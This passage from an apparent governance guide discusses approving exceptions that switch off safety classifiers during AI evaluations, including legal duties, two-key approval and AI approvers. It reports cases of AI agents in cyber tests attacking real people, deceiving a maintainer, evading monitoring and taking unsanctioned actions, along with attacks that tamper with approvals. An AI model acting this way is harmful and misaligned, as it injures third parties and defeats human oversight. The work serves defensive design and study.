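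### Acts that need their own decision

A class grant makes sense when the committee can give reasons in advance that will hold for nearly every case in the class. Evaluations in a sealed environment meet this test. Giving outside researchers a model without classifiers is harder to approve as a class, because the decision depends almost entirely on who they are, whom they work for and how well they protect their computers. The committee could approve a procedure for vetting them, but if it approved only "access for suitable researchers", it would leave someone else to decide who is suitable.

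Irreversible acts are also poor candidates for an advance grant. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features that should determine how a task is delegated, and argue that tasks with permanent effects in the real world, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter safeguards. If the committee misjudges a class of reversible acts, it can learn from the first exception and revoke the grant before the second. The clearest example of an irreversible act in AI is publishing a model's weights. People can copy them within minutes, and the committee could not get them back by revoking the grant.

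What a model does while a classifier is off may be irreversible, even though the classifier can be switched back on. In AISI's cyber tests, agents with open internet access acted against real people and organisations, and restoring a safeguard afterwards could not have undone those actions. A test with the classifier off belongs in a class grant only if it runs in an isolated environment that contains its effects. Without that isolation, the committee should treat the test as irreversible.

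### Duties that no committee can waive

A company's committee can suspend only the company's own rules. It cannot, for example, waive outside deadlines for reporting incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists the main ones. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. A grant that told the team to hold all incident reports until day 90 would not excuse anyone from these deadlines.

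SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), forbids developers to adopt any policy that prevents staff who manage critical safety risks from reporting to the authorities a specific and substantial danger that they have reasonable cause to believe exists. A confidentiality clause in a grant therefore needs an exception for such reports.

The purpose stated in a grant may also affect what the developer has to report. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation that the developer designed to elicit it. An exploit-writing test is not designed to elicit deception, so if M-2 deceived the monitoring software to get out of the sandbox during such a test, the developer might have to report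 it, even though the committee had approved the test.

### When an exception breaches a published framework

SB 53 also makes some of a company's own promises legally binding. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Failing to comply can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. If a court treated ten exceptions under one unlawful grant as ten violations, the maximum would be $10 million, though AGORA's text does not specify how to count them.

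The text of SB 53 does not make internal approval a defence for departing from the framework. It excuses false or misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but this exception does not cover departures. Two conscientious approvals might persuade the Attorney General to seek a lower penalty or none, but the departure would still be a breach.

The result for the worked example therefore depends on what the developer has published. If its framework commits it to running classifiers on every frontier model at all times, each exception breaks that commitment. If the commitment covers only models that customers can use, an internal test without classifiers doesn't break it. The developer could also commit to running classifiers "except in safety evaluations approved under our exception procedure". Following the procedure would then comply with the framework, but the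 procedure would also become binding, so an exception made without the head's approval could lead to a fine for the company as well as an internal reprimand.

The drafter also has to identify which document an exception might depart from. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for trusted users with exemptions from classifiers, so giving someone such an exemption does not depart from it. But Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. Similarly, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, and its Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The Governance Framework lists multi-party approval among the access controls that protect model weights, so an exception that let one engineer copy weights without anyone else's approval would be hard to reconcile with it. It is less clear that a sealed internal test without classifiers would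 conflict with the framework's risk assessment process, which covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only some risks from internal use.

Skipping paperwork can cause the same legal trouble as skipping a safeguard. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three further violations for releasing models without publishing the risk tiers described in the Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. A grant that lets a team postpone an assessment or a report therefore needs the same legal check as one that lets a team turn off a filter.

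A developer that needs an exception its framework forbids should amend the framework first. SB 53 makes this fairly easy, since the developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. Two 14-day exceptions could begin and end in that time, before the public had seen the new wording. Publishing first would be more prudent, because the Attorney General might argue that the old framework still applied.

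If a law punishes a company for breaking its promises but largely lets it choose what to promise, the company has a reason to promise little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. More detail would leave less room for exceptions. New York's law already requires more detailed frameworks than California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Because the legal requirements could change during a grant, one that is lawful on day 0 may need another check before day 90.

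### What the EU Code allows

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they meet the EU's AI Act, and that the Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories.

For the worked example, the Code supports having exceptions. It requires signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to their models, including, where appropriate, the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, under suitable security measures. A developer that kept its classifiers on in every test could find it difficult to meet this requirement.

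The European Commission's chapter also lets a signatory depart from many of its listed security measures, for instance because its infrastructure is unusual. The signatory must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the choice in its report on the model. This is a compensating control with a strict standard, because the alternative must achieve the original objective in full. The rule does not cover safety measures such as classifiers, for which the main question is whether the measures as a whole keep the risks acceptable. If it did, the monitoring in the example would not qualify, because it only detects dangerous output that a classifier would have blocked.

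That question also limits what a committee can approve. Signatories may continue to develop or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable, so a committee could not issue a grant to keep using a model that had failed the developer's own criteria. If an exception departs from the developer's framework, the next framework assessment, due at least every 12 months, must record the departure and the reason for it, though under the Code this record does not excuse the departure.

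### The case for broad grants

Narrow grants can make a process unworkable. If the developer finishes a new model version every two weeks, and the committee takes four weeks to add each one to the grant, every version will be out of date before the team is allowed to test it. Evaluators with a deadline will then look for another way, perhaps by using an old internal server that never had classifiers or by describing a forbidden test as a permitted one. A broad grant would at least bring these tests into the approved environment and the log. Judge Leventhal made the same argument for waivers, that a rule survives better with a safety valve.

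The argument for a broad grant is strongest where delay is the problem, but a committee can reduce delay without approving tests it has never considered. It could let two members add a model version within two working days if nothing else in the grant changes. It could also ask the head to record every request that falls outside the grant. Twenty such requests for the same kind of test would be good evidence that the class is too narrow. A broad grant would have allowed these tests without anyone asking whether they were wise. No developer appears to publish figures on how often slow approvals lead staff to bypass a safety rule, so the size of the benefit from faster approval is a guess.

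A grant can also be broad in some fields and narrow in others. The choice among 30 registered evaluations matters relatively little within a sealed environment, so the committee can allow the team to run any of them. A single extra network connection could matter more than all 30, so the committee should keep that decision for itself.

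## Using a grant: the lower authority's decision in each case

Once the committee has signed the grant, the team can ask the head of evaluations for exceptions. Software can do much of the checking, such as comparing names and dates, but a person still has to decide whether a particular test is worth the risk.

### One request from start to finish

On day 30, the lead evaluator asks to measure how well M-2 writes exploits. The team has already run the evaluation's 60 tasks with the classifiers on, and the classifiers blocked 41. The request covers only those 41 tasks, from day 32 to day 37. The developer will use the result to decide whether M-2 needs stronger protection before release.

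This is a better argument than "classifiers distort our results" because it shows what the team cannot learn with the safeguard on and shortens the exception from a possible 14 days to six. The table shows each stage of the request through to its end.

| Step | What software can settle | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need, day 30 | Whether the form is complete | Whether the result could change what the developer does |
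| Grant in force | Its dates, and any recorded revocation or early end | Whether an event that ends the grant has happened without anyone recording it |
| Scope | The requester's name, M-2's hash, the tool list and the date of the register entry | Whether the 41 tasks really belong to the registered evaluation |
| Cap | That the head has issued three of the ten exceptions | Whether this test deserves the fourth |
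| Judgement, day 31 | Nothing | Whether a safer test would do, and whether the risk is acceptable this week |
| Compensating controls, day 32 | That the log and the connection monitor are running | Whether the engineer checked the isolation properly, and whether the person watching can spot trouble |
| Permission issued, day 32 | That it covers one evaluation of one version and ends on day 37 | Nothing more, since the head approved it on day 31 |
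| Notice to the committee | Sending the copy | Whether the committee should step in |
| Closure, day 35 | Switching the classifiers on and closing the log | Whether the log matches the request |

The software has to check the count and record each new exception in one step. Suppose the limit is ten, and the head has issued nine exceptions and then approves two more requests at almost the same moment. If the software checks the count for both before it records either, both go through and the team gets eleven. Records can also be lost when several programs write to the log at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a control system for AI agents and found that its log lost 9.66% of records with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long.

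Software can also enforce the ban on approving one's own request. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a system for managing the documents that AI agents rely on, in which even a senior reviewer cannot approve a version they wrote. The system enforces this rule at the step that changes the document's status, rather than in the user interface, so a faulty or altered app cannot get around it.

Some designs try to automate part of the judgement. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a language model labels each action that an agent proposes, for example as clear or ambiguous and as high or low risk, and fixed rules then decide whether to allow it. The rules deny a high-risk action if it is ambiguous or not essential to the task. This is a good default for the head too, and the fixed rules make the last step predictable. But the head has to judge whether a test is essential, and in *MetaPermit* the model makes that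 judgement when it labels the action.

The head can start on the M-2 request by asking what the developer would do if the model solved none of the 41 tasks, and what it would do if the model solved all of them. If the developer would do the same thing in both cases, the test is unnecessary. The head then has to check how the team will run it. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to confirm that a challenge is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. It also wants the model to try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision, and wants every prompt to state the limits as instructions, not as facts about the environment. The last request follows from incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in which evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. This may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found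 were real.

On day 32, the log and the monitor must start before the classifiers are switched off. If the log fails on day 34, the classifiers come back on at once. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates permission to act from the technical ability to act. If the environment is down for repairs on day 32, the head's approval stands but the test cannot start, and a spare server cannot be used instead, even if it could run M-2. The exception still ends on day 37, because the head judged the risk for the original dates.

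The committee's copy is for information. Silence from the committee does not count as a further approval, and the head cannot later cite it as one.

The team finishes two days early, on day 35, and closes the exception. It has still used one of its ten exceptions, but the classifiers are back on sooner. The head then compares the log with the request. If the log shows a 42nd task, someone ran a test that the head never approved, even if the task was harmless.

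### In scope but refused, out of scope and sent up

M-2 solved 33 of the 41 tasks, and the developer decided to strengthen its protection. On day 52, the team asks to repeat the test five times so that the published chart has smaller error bars. The request passes every automatic check, since the evaluation was on the register on day 0, the hash matches and the grant has exceptions left. The head should still refuse. The repeats would mean more days without classifiers, and smaller error bars don't justify that when the developer has already acted on the result and no plausible second result would reverse its decision.

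A head who checked only whether this request was within the grant's scope would approve it. When refusing it, the head should write down the reason. A team told that "no decision depends on this" can come back with a request that a decision does depend on. Without a reason, the team learns only to try again with different wording.

On day 55, the team asks to give M-3 a debugger (a tool for inspecting running programs), which Annex B does not list. The head thinks it is harmless and may well be right, but has no power to approve it. If anyone gave M-3 the debugger, the grant would end at once under its own terms, and the team would lose its remaining exceptions. The head should send the request to the committee with an opinion attached.

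Researchers' terms for AI agents blur this limit slightly. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a delegation of part of a user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. In the two-key design, only the committee can expand the grant.

### Urgent requests and absent approvers

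Late on day 61, a researcher warns the developer that customers may be able to make M-3 write an exploit for a newly discovered flaw. The team wants to find out that night. The head can answer within the hour, and might accept a three-line request and ask for the full form the next day. But the isolation check and the monitoring have to stay, since tired people in a hurry are more likely to misconfigure something.

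If the new flaw doesn't belong to any evaluation that was on the register on day 0, the request has to go up through whatever fast route the committee has set up. Meanwhile, the developer can block suspicious requests or suspend some customers' access without an exception, because both steps add protection. In many emergencies these steps are more urgent than the test, which can wait until morning.

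If the head does not answer, the classifiers stay on. Jing's system likewise treats an unanswered request as denied after a fixed time, and records the denial without attributing it to anyone. Labelling these denials separately is worth copying, because five refusals by the head might mean the team is asking for the wrong tests, while five unanswered requests probably mean the head needs a substitute.

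A request can also become invalid while it waits for approval. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the software saves the exact request, lets the agent do other work, and resumes the request unchanged after approval. This prevents anyone from altering the request while it waits, but if the head approves a Thursday request the following Monday, the grant may have ended or another test may have used the last exception. The software should therefore repeat its checks just before the test starts.

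### Why exceptions need checking together

An exception that is safe by itself can be dangerous when combined with another. AISI ran its July 2026 test with the classifiers off and internet access on, so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. Each setting had a good reason, but together they meant that an agent whose attacks weren't filtered could reach real people.

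Without internet access, the agent could not have reached the software maintainer it tried to deceive. With the classifiers on, it might have failed to produce the malicious code, though this is less certain. Most runs went as intended. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and the models tested took them in ten of 122 runs overall. Someone who reviewed five of the 122 runs at random would have found no unsanctioned actions about 65% of the time, so a short trial is weak evidence that a combination is safe.

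AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its testing. AISI (2026) also holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. An approver should therefore never count the model's good behaviour as one of the remaining safeguards.

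The incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July involved the same two conditions. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, but the internet was open only because of a mistake in an outside evaluator's environment. A register of approved exceptions would have shown only the first of these missing safeguards. The check therefore has to cover the actual state of the system as well as the paperwork.

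A developer could automate much of the check for conflicts between exceptions by having each exception list the safeguards it suspends and the safeguards it relies on. Suppose the M-2 exception suspends the classifiers and relies on network isolation. Another officer, under a different grant, issues an exception that suspends network isolation on the same machines for a web-browsing test. Each officer has followed their own grant, but the second exception removes the compensating control that made the first acceptable. Software that compares the lists would find the conflict and block whichever exception came later. Four live exceptions make six pairs and ten make 45, which software can check easily but would be a lot of work for an officer who normally sees only one team's requests.

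Comparing tests in pairs can miss problems that arise only when three run together. For example, three tests might all rely on the same engineer, who could respond to two alarms at once but not three. Limits on the total help with this. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built an approval system for AI agents that counts a user's recent actions together, so that an agent cannot split one large payment into many small ones. By default, after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, the agent needs fresh approval even if an earlier grant would have covered the next action.

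Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that uses an agent's history and budgets to reject prohibited combinations. Its guarantee assumes that the system admits actions one at a time. A register would fail if two officers approved conflicting exceptions at the same moment, just as a counter fails when requests are simultaneous. Few organisations seem to have reached even this stage with their agents. The reviewers' checklist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a question that most deployments cannot yet answer satisfactorily: whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination.

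### Limits that software can enforce

Much of the recent work on enforcing permissions concerns AI agents, because an agent can take thousands of actions while its user is away. The user sets limits in advance, and software checks each action against them. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store these limits as relationships between users, agents and resources. In their example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department's workspace. The agent can open a folder only if, at that moment, someone entitled to see the folder has delegated that access to it and its session is in the folder's workspace. When the hour is up, the delegation expires and the agent loses access without anyone having to remove it.

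Their scheme can also limit how often an agent may pass its authority on. A limit of zero forbids this, which is the right setting for a head of evaluations who may not delegate. They prove that their rules add agents' permissions without changing those of the people already in the system, and they measured the scheme's speed on large artificial datasets. This is good evidence that the logic works, but little evidence about whether an organisation would write sensible limits.

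When a delegation needs approval from several people, Ibrahim and Li require a separate trusted check to succeed before the system records it. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) gives a fuller rule. A proposal fails if anyone with a veto rejects it or if the rejections reach a set number. Otherwise, it passes if enough evaluators approve and goes to a higher level if they don't.

For two-key approval, the software must require both the committee's and the head's signatures. A rule that accepts any two approvals from a pool of five people is not two-key approval, because two evaluators can approve each other's tests without involving the committee or the head.

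### Binding an approval to one exact action

An approval is worth little if someone can change the action afterwards. To prevent this, Kodathala and colleagues use a gateway, a separate computer that the agent cannot control. The gateway turns the proposed action into a standard description with every recipient, amount and file. It computes a hash of the description and shows the user a summary built from that description. The user's phone signs the hash. The gateway then carries out the stored action only once and before a deadline, whatever the agent sends later.

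One paper tested four ways of cheating after an approval, including swapping the details and using the same approval twice. All four succeeded every time against approvals that covered a whole session, and none succeeded against the paper's own system.

For the M-2 test, the head would sign a hash of a file that lists the model version, the 41 tasks, the tools, the environment and the dates. If anyone added a task, the hash would no longer match and the classifiers would stay on. *ZeroGate* (2026) applies a similar principle to agents by requiring a separate approval for each distinct effect, although the same evidence can support more than one approval. The engineer's isolation check on day 32 could therefore support two exceptions that day, but the head would have to approve each of them.

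Jing found that the signature has to cover the exact bytes that will run. An early version of his system checked only the description of an action, and in two of seven trials a program that someone had altered after approval deleted a decoy file. After he bound each approval to the program's exact bytes, the attack failed in all seven trials. Across his tests of tampering and forged or reused approvals, a final check of the file raised the share of blocked attempts from 61.3% to 90.3%.

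The same study shows why binding is not enough. Disguised harmful commands succeeded 98.3% of the time with no controls, 30.8% with all of Jing's approval controls, and 7.7% when an operating-system sandbox was added. But the full system also refused six of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%), because the approval rules and the sandbox differed on which folders an agent could write to. A developer could have the same problem if its grant and its sandbox were based on different lists.

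An exception for a safety test depends on the sandbox even more than these experiments suggest. A user's approval of a $50 payment to a named person fixes the whole effect, but when the head approves a six-day test of M-2, the hash fixes only the starting conditions, and nobody knows what the model will do on day 34.

Kodathala and colleagues also let users tick "allow similar", which creates a small grant. The grant fixes the recipient and nearly every other detail, lets the amount vary up to a cap, and has an end time and a maximum number of uses. Unlike the committee's grant, it needs no second decision for each use. In one simulation, an approver accepted 30% of requests without reading them. Attempts to redirect messages to a new recipient succeeded 30% of the time when the approver judged every request, and 70% of the time when the system offered grants, because one careless tick also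 covered later uses.

### Whether an AI system may hold the second key

Nothing in the design forbids the lead evaluator from using an AI agent to plan tests and file requests, as long as a named team member answers for those requests. The danger is that the agent also describes what it wants to do. The *Authorization Architectures* checklist includes the question of whether any permission depends on a model being truthful about its intent. To avoid relying on the agent's truthfulness, the request form should take the model version and tool list directly from the developer's records and mark the agent's explanation as unverified.

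An agent can also get approval by sending requests until the approver tires. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to approve as requests pile up. Flooding this approver with requests succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time even against their own system, which allowed one pending request per session and locked the requester out after three refusals. No real people took part, so the percentages depend on assumptions about fatigue, but a head who receives 30 requests a day from a tireless agent is clearly at risk of approving too readily.

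The natural remedy is to let another AI system do the approving. Michael and Roesner found, in a survey summarised in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), that commercial agents often make users choose between burdensome manual approval and automatic decisions by a language model. An experiment by Kodathala and colleagues supports the automatic option. They asked 15 language models to judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. When the models saw the summary that the gateway had built, they caught 98% of the attacks. The experiment's 6,120 decisions cost less than $9 in total.

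Human approvers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and so left those environments in use too long.

The same models caught just 30% of the attacks when they saw only the requesting agent's own description. In one case, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss as asked but secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's summary. An AI approver can therefore decide only as well as the facts it receives allow. The head of evaluations can ask the engineer about the sandbox, but a model that reads a form depends on the form's designer to ask for the right facts.

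The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when given the full summary. Most of these refusals occurred because messages in the test contained placeholder text, which the models reasonably treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, the rate was 2%.

An approver that is right 98% of the time is less reassuring if the requester can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, three attempts would succeed about 6% of the time and 35 attempts just over half the time. Real attempts are not independent, but a model can give different answers to the same request. Jing gave three models the same cases five times each, on settings meant to minimise randomness, and the five answers were consistent in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. An AI approver needs a firm limit on repeat requests, and a person should review any request that it has refused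 before.

Jing also told these models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and reports that they permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. This is weaker evidence against AI approvers than it seems, because his main figures count a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would simply confirm its own request. If the request went to the head of evaluations instead, asking would often be the right response.

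A more serious objection is that two copies of a model share their blind spots, whereas two people in different jobs usually have different reasons for approving a request. Jing cites an industry analysis that warns of agents getting around separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. If M-1 approved tests of M-2, a weakness that both versions had inherited could affect both the test and the approval. Tomašev and colleagues add that an AI agent may be reluctant to reject requests because its training inclines it to please and to follow instructions.

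*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI paper, replayed the July test in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. This suggests that a model's stated judgement is a poor guide to its conduct, which is worrying in an approver. But the model's direct answers were often better than its behaviour in the middle of a task. This gives some support to putting the question to a separate copy that has no task to finish, although a copy that only approves requests could have failings of its own.

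On this evidence, an AI system should be able to block an exception but not to issue one. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a similar rule for releasing payments. If an AI assistant made the request, the assistant must sign, and so must either the human customer or the underwriter who insures the deal, so the money can be released without the customer's signature. The rule for tests without classifiers should be stricter and always require the head's signature. If the AI wrongly refused between 2% and 16% of sound requests, it would block at most one or two of the ten exceptions in the grant, and the head could take those to the committee.

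Even if the AI has only a veto, a head who sees that it has found no problem may stop looking for one, and the AI would then be making the decision in practice. The software can reduce this risk by hiding the AI's answer until the head has recorded a decision and the reasons for it.

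## Why both approvals are required

On day 0, the safety committee can weigh a grant against what other teams want, the company's public promises and the risk the company already carries, but it doesn't have the facts that emerge later. The head of evaluations has those facts but also has a reason to approve, because the head's job is to get evaluations finished.

The committee's incentives are roughly the opposite of the head's. If a test causes an accident, people will ask why the committee allowed it, but hardly anyone will ask about a useful test that never ran. If each decided every case alone, the committee would probably refuse too many tests and the head too few. Requiring both to agree favours refusal rather than averaging out the two biases, because either can stop a test alone. That is a sensible default where a mistake could do lasting damage, although it means losing some good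 tests.

If a company didn't require the head's approval, software could issue any exception within the grant's scope. In the worked example, the software would have approved the five repeat tests that the head refused on day 52, since they passed every automatic check. If the company didn't require the committee's approval, the head could have given M-3 the debugger on day 55 based on a personal belief that it was harmless.

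### Leaders who could exempt themselves

A rule does not bind someone who can waive it for themselves. Suppose the chief executive wants to use M-3 without classifiers or logs for private strategy work. If their own approval is enough, the rule restrains everyone except the person who could do the most with an unrestricted model.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider an extreme version of this problem, in which a small group seizes a country using AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as hacking and military strategy. Leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, who can refuse. AI that replaced these people would remove that restraint. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to limit access to their most powerful models, but warn that chief executives could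 demand unmonitored access for themselves and that employees would find it hard to stop them. An executive might argue, for example, that such access would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability.

Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds against a company's most senior people. They suggest requiring several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, or allowing access only through an interface that logs and monitors use. They also want different teams to control different stages of development, so that no one person could build a hidden loyalty into a model. A more drastic option is to stop training general models without guardrails, so that none exists for an executive to ask for. The company would instead fine-tune a model without guardrails for a particular evaluation and perhaps delete it afterwards.

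Requiring two approvals doesn't rule out abuse, since two people might conspire and a powerful leader could remove many safeguards of this kind. But it may still stop leaders who would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Such a leader might not even consider seizing power until an unrestricted model suggested a plan. Some safeguards are also hard to remove without other powerful people noticing and resisting.

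All this is reasoning about future systems, and the report does not estimate how many leaders would try such a thing. The case for a second key holds even without a coup, because an impatient executive who sincerely believes the rule is a waste of time can also do a lot of damage if nobody else has to agree.

Requiring two approvals is not much use if one person controls both approvers. A chief executive who appoints the committee and can dismiss the head may only need to wait for a more agreeable head. The grant in the worked example partly deals with this because it ends if the head leaves, so the chief executive would have to return to the committee. At least some committee members should therefore answer to the board and not to the chief executive.

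### Two reviews of the same case

Another common argument for a second approver is that two people seldom make the same mistake. How much this helps depends on how often their mistakes coincide. Let p1 be the chance that the first reviewer misses a fault and p2 the chance that the second does. The chance that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and positive if they tend to miss the same faults. The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second adds the effect of any shared blind spots.

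Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r = 0, both reviewers miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1% of faults. If r = 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5% of faults, which means the second reviewer misses 55% of the faults the first missed. If r = 1, the second reviewer catches none of the faults the first missed.

The correlation can also be slightly negative, which is better than independence. With these miss rates, r can fall to about −0.11, where each reviewer catches everything the other misses. A security engineer and a biologist might come closer to this than two security engineers would.

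A second reviewer will also block some good requests. If each reviewer independently refuses 10% of good requests, together they refuse 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the correlation between their wrongful refusals is 0.5, they refuse 14.5%. Reviewers who think alike therefore block fewer good requests, but they also catch fewer bad ones.

### Why a grant works differently

When the committee has approved exceptions in advance, only the head reviews each request within the grant's scope. The committee is certain to miss any fault in an individual request, so p1 is 1 and the formula reduces to p2, the head's chance of missing the fault.

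The committee's grant adds protection by limiting which requests the head can approve. Suppose teams make 200 requests in a year, 10 of them harmful. A head who decides alone and misses 20% of the harmful requests will pass two. If the committee has issued a grant that covers only 150 of the requests, including two harmful ones, the head will pass 0.4 harmful requests on average (2 × 0.2). The other 50 requests, eight of them harmful, go to separate review.

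Some of those eight may still get through. Suppose an exception outside the grant needs approval from both the committee and the head, and the committee misses 10% of harmful requests when it reads them individually. The table shows how many harmful requests would pass in total, depending on how often both miss the same request.

| Arrangement | Requests the committee reads | Harmful requests passed if r = 0 | Harmful requests passed if r = 0.5 |
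|---|---|---|---|
| The head decides alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both review every request | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Grant, with both reviewing requests outside it | 50 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

On these figures, the grant is clearly safer than approval by the head alone, but less safe than having both the head and the committee read every request. Its advantage is that the committee reads 50 requests instead of 200. If reading all 200 made the committee miss 30% of harmful requests, double review would pass 0.6 harmful requests even with r = 0, slightly more than the grant. Whether the grant is less safe than double review therefore depends partly on how well the committee reads when it is busy.

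The figure of 0.4 also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the head is as good at spotting the two harmful requests inside the scope as the eight outside it. Those two fell within the scope because the committee did not foresee the danger, and the head may not see it either. The head misses two of the ten harmful requests overall. If those are the two inside the scope, both will pass, and the grant will have achieved nothing. If they are both among the other eight, no harmful request within the scope will pass.

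A mistake in a grant can also have wider effects than a mistake about one case. A head who misreads a report may allow one bad test, but a committee that wrongly permits internet access makes every exception under the grant more dangerous.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. Researchers have compared two checkers with one, so the practice provides useful evidence on double review. It is less informative about approving a class of exceptions in advance, because both nurses examine the same dose.

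*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a trial in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations. The researchers hid errors among the medicines. The nurses sometimes checked alone and sometimes made *independent double checks*, in which each nurse separately verified details such as the drug and the dose. They caught 66.3% of errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks.

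This is a real gain, but smaller than it would be if the nurses' misses were independent. In that case, two nurses who each caught 66.3% would together catch 88.6%. Correlated misses could explain the shortfall, with an r of about 0.49. Another possible explanation is that the nurses tried less hard in pairs. If each caught only 53% when someone else was also checking, together they would catch about 78% even with independent misses.

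The trial found signs of reduced effort, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A correlation of 0.49 is therefore probably too high, but we can't tell by how much from these averages.

The benefit of a second check depended heavily on the nurses' experience. Among experienced nurses, detection rose from 63.2% with one check to 82.5% with two. Among early-career nurses, it fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, though this could be due to chance. Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. An AI company might likewise get little from a second approver who is new to the job and assumes that the first has already looked.

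Earlier research was less encouraging. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checks led to fewer errors or less harm than one. They rated only three of the studies as good quality. One of these found significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy.

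PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* disputes the discouraging reading and argues that both good studies of effectiveness favour double checks. One was a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. A planted dosing error was caught by 7 of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check and 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The second check seems to have helped, but two-thirds of the pairs who used it still missed the error.

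In ordinary practice, a second check may prevent only a few errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The difference is one error for roughly every 1,160 medications, and the researchers who made the comparison questioned whether it mattered clinically. For tests that could let a model attack real people, avoiding one failure in 1,160 might be well worth a few minutes of a second approver's time.

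The results are mixed partly because "double check" can mean different things. In a *primed* check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug, which makes the second nurse more likely to see what they expect. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double-Checking*, point out that a record of a completed double check does not show whether the second nurse checked independently.

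A request form can prime the head of evaluations in the same way. If it begins with the team's statement that the environment is sealed, the head may glance at the engineer's results only to confirm that claim. The form should show those results first, and the team's conclusion only after the head has recorded a view.

### Three people and one mistaken payment

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics firm Revlon, but it sent them almost $900 million. Three people let the payment through under the bank's extended form of maker-checker, in which one person entered the payment, a second checked it and a third, more senior, approved it.

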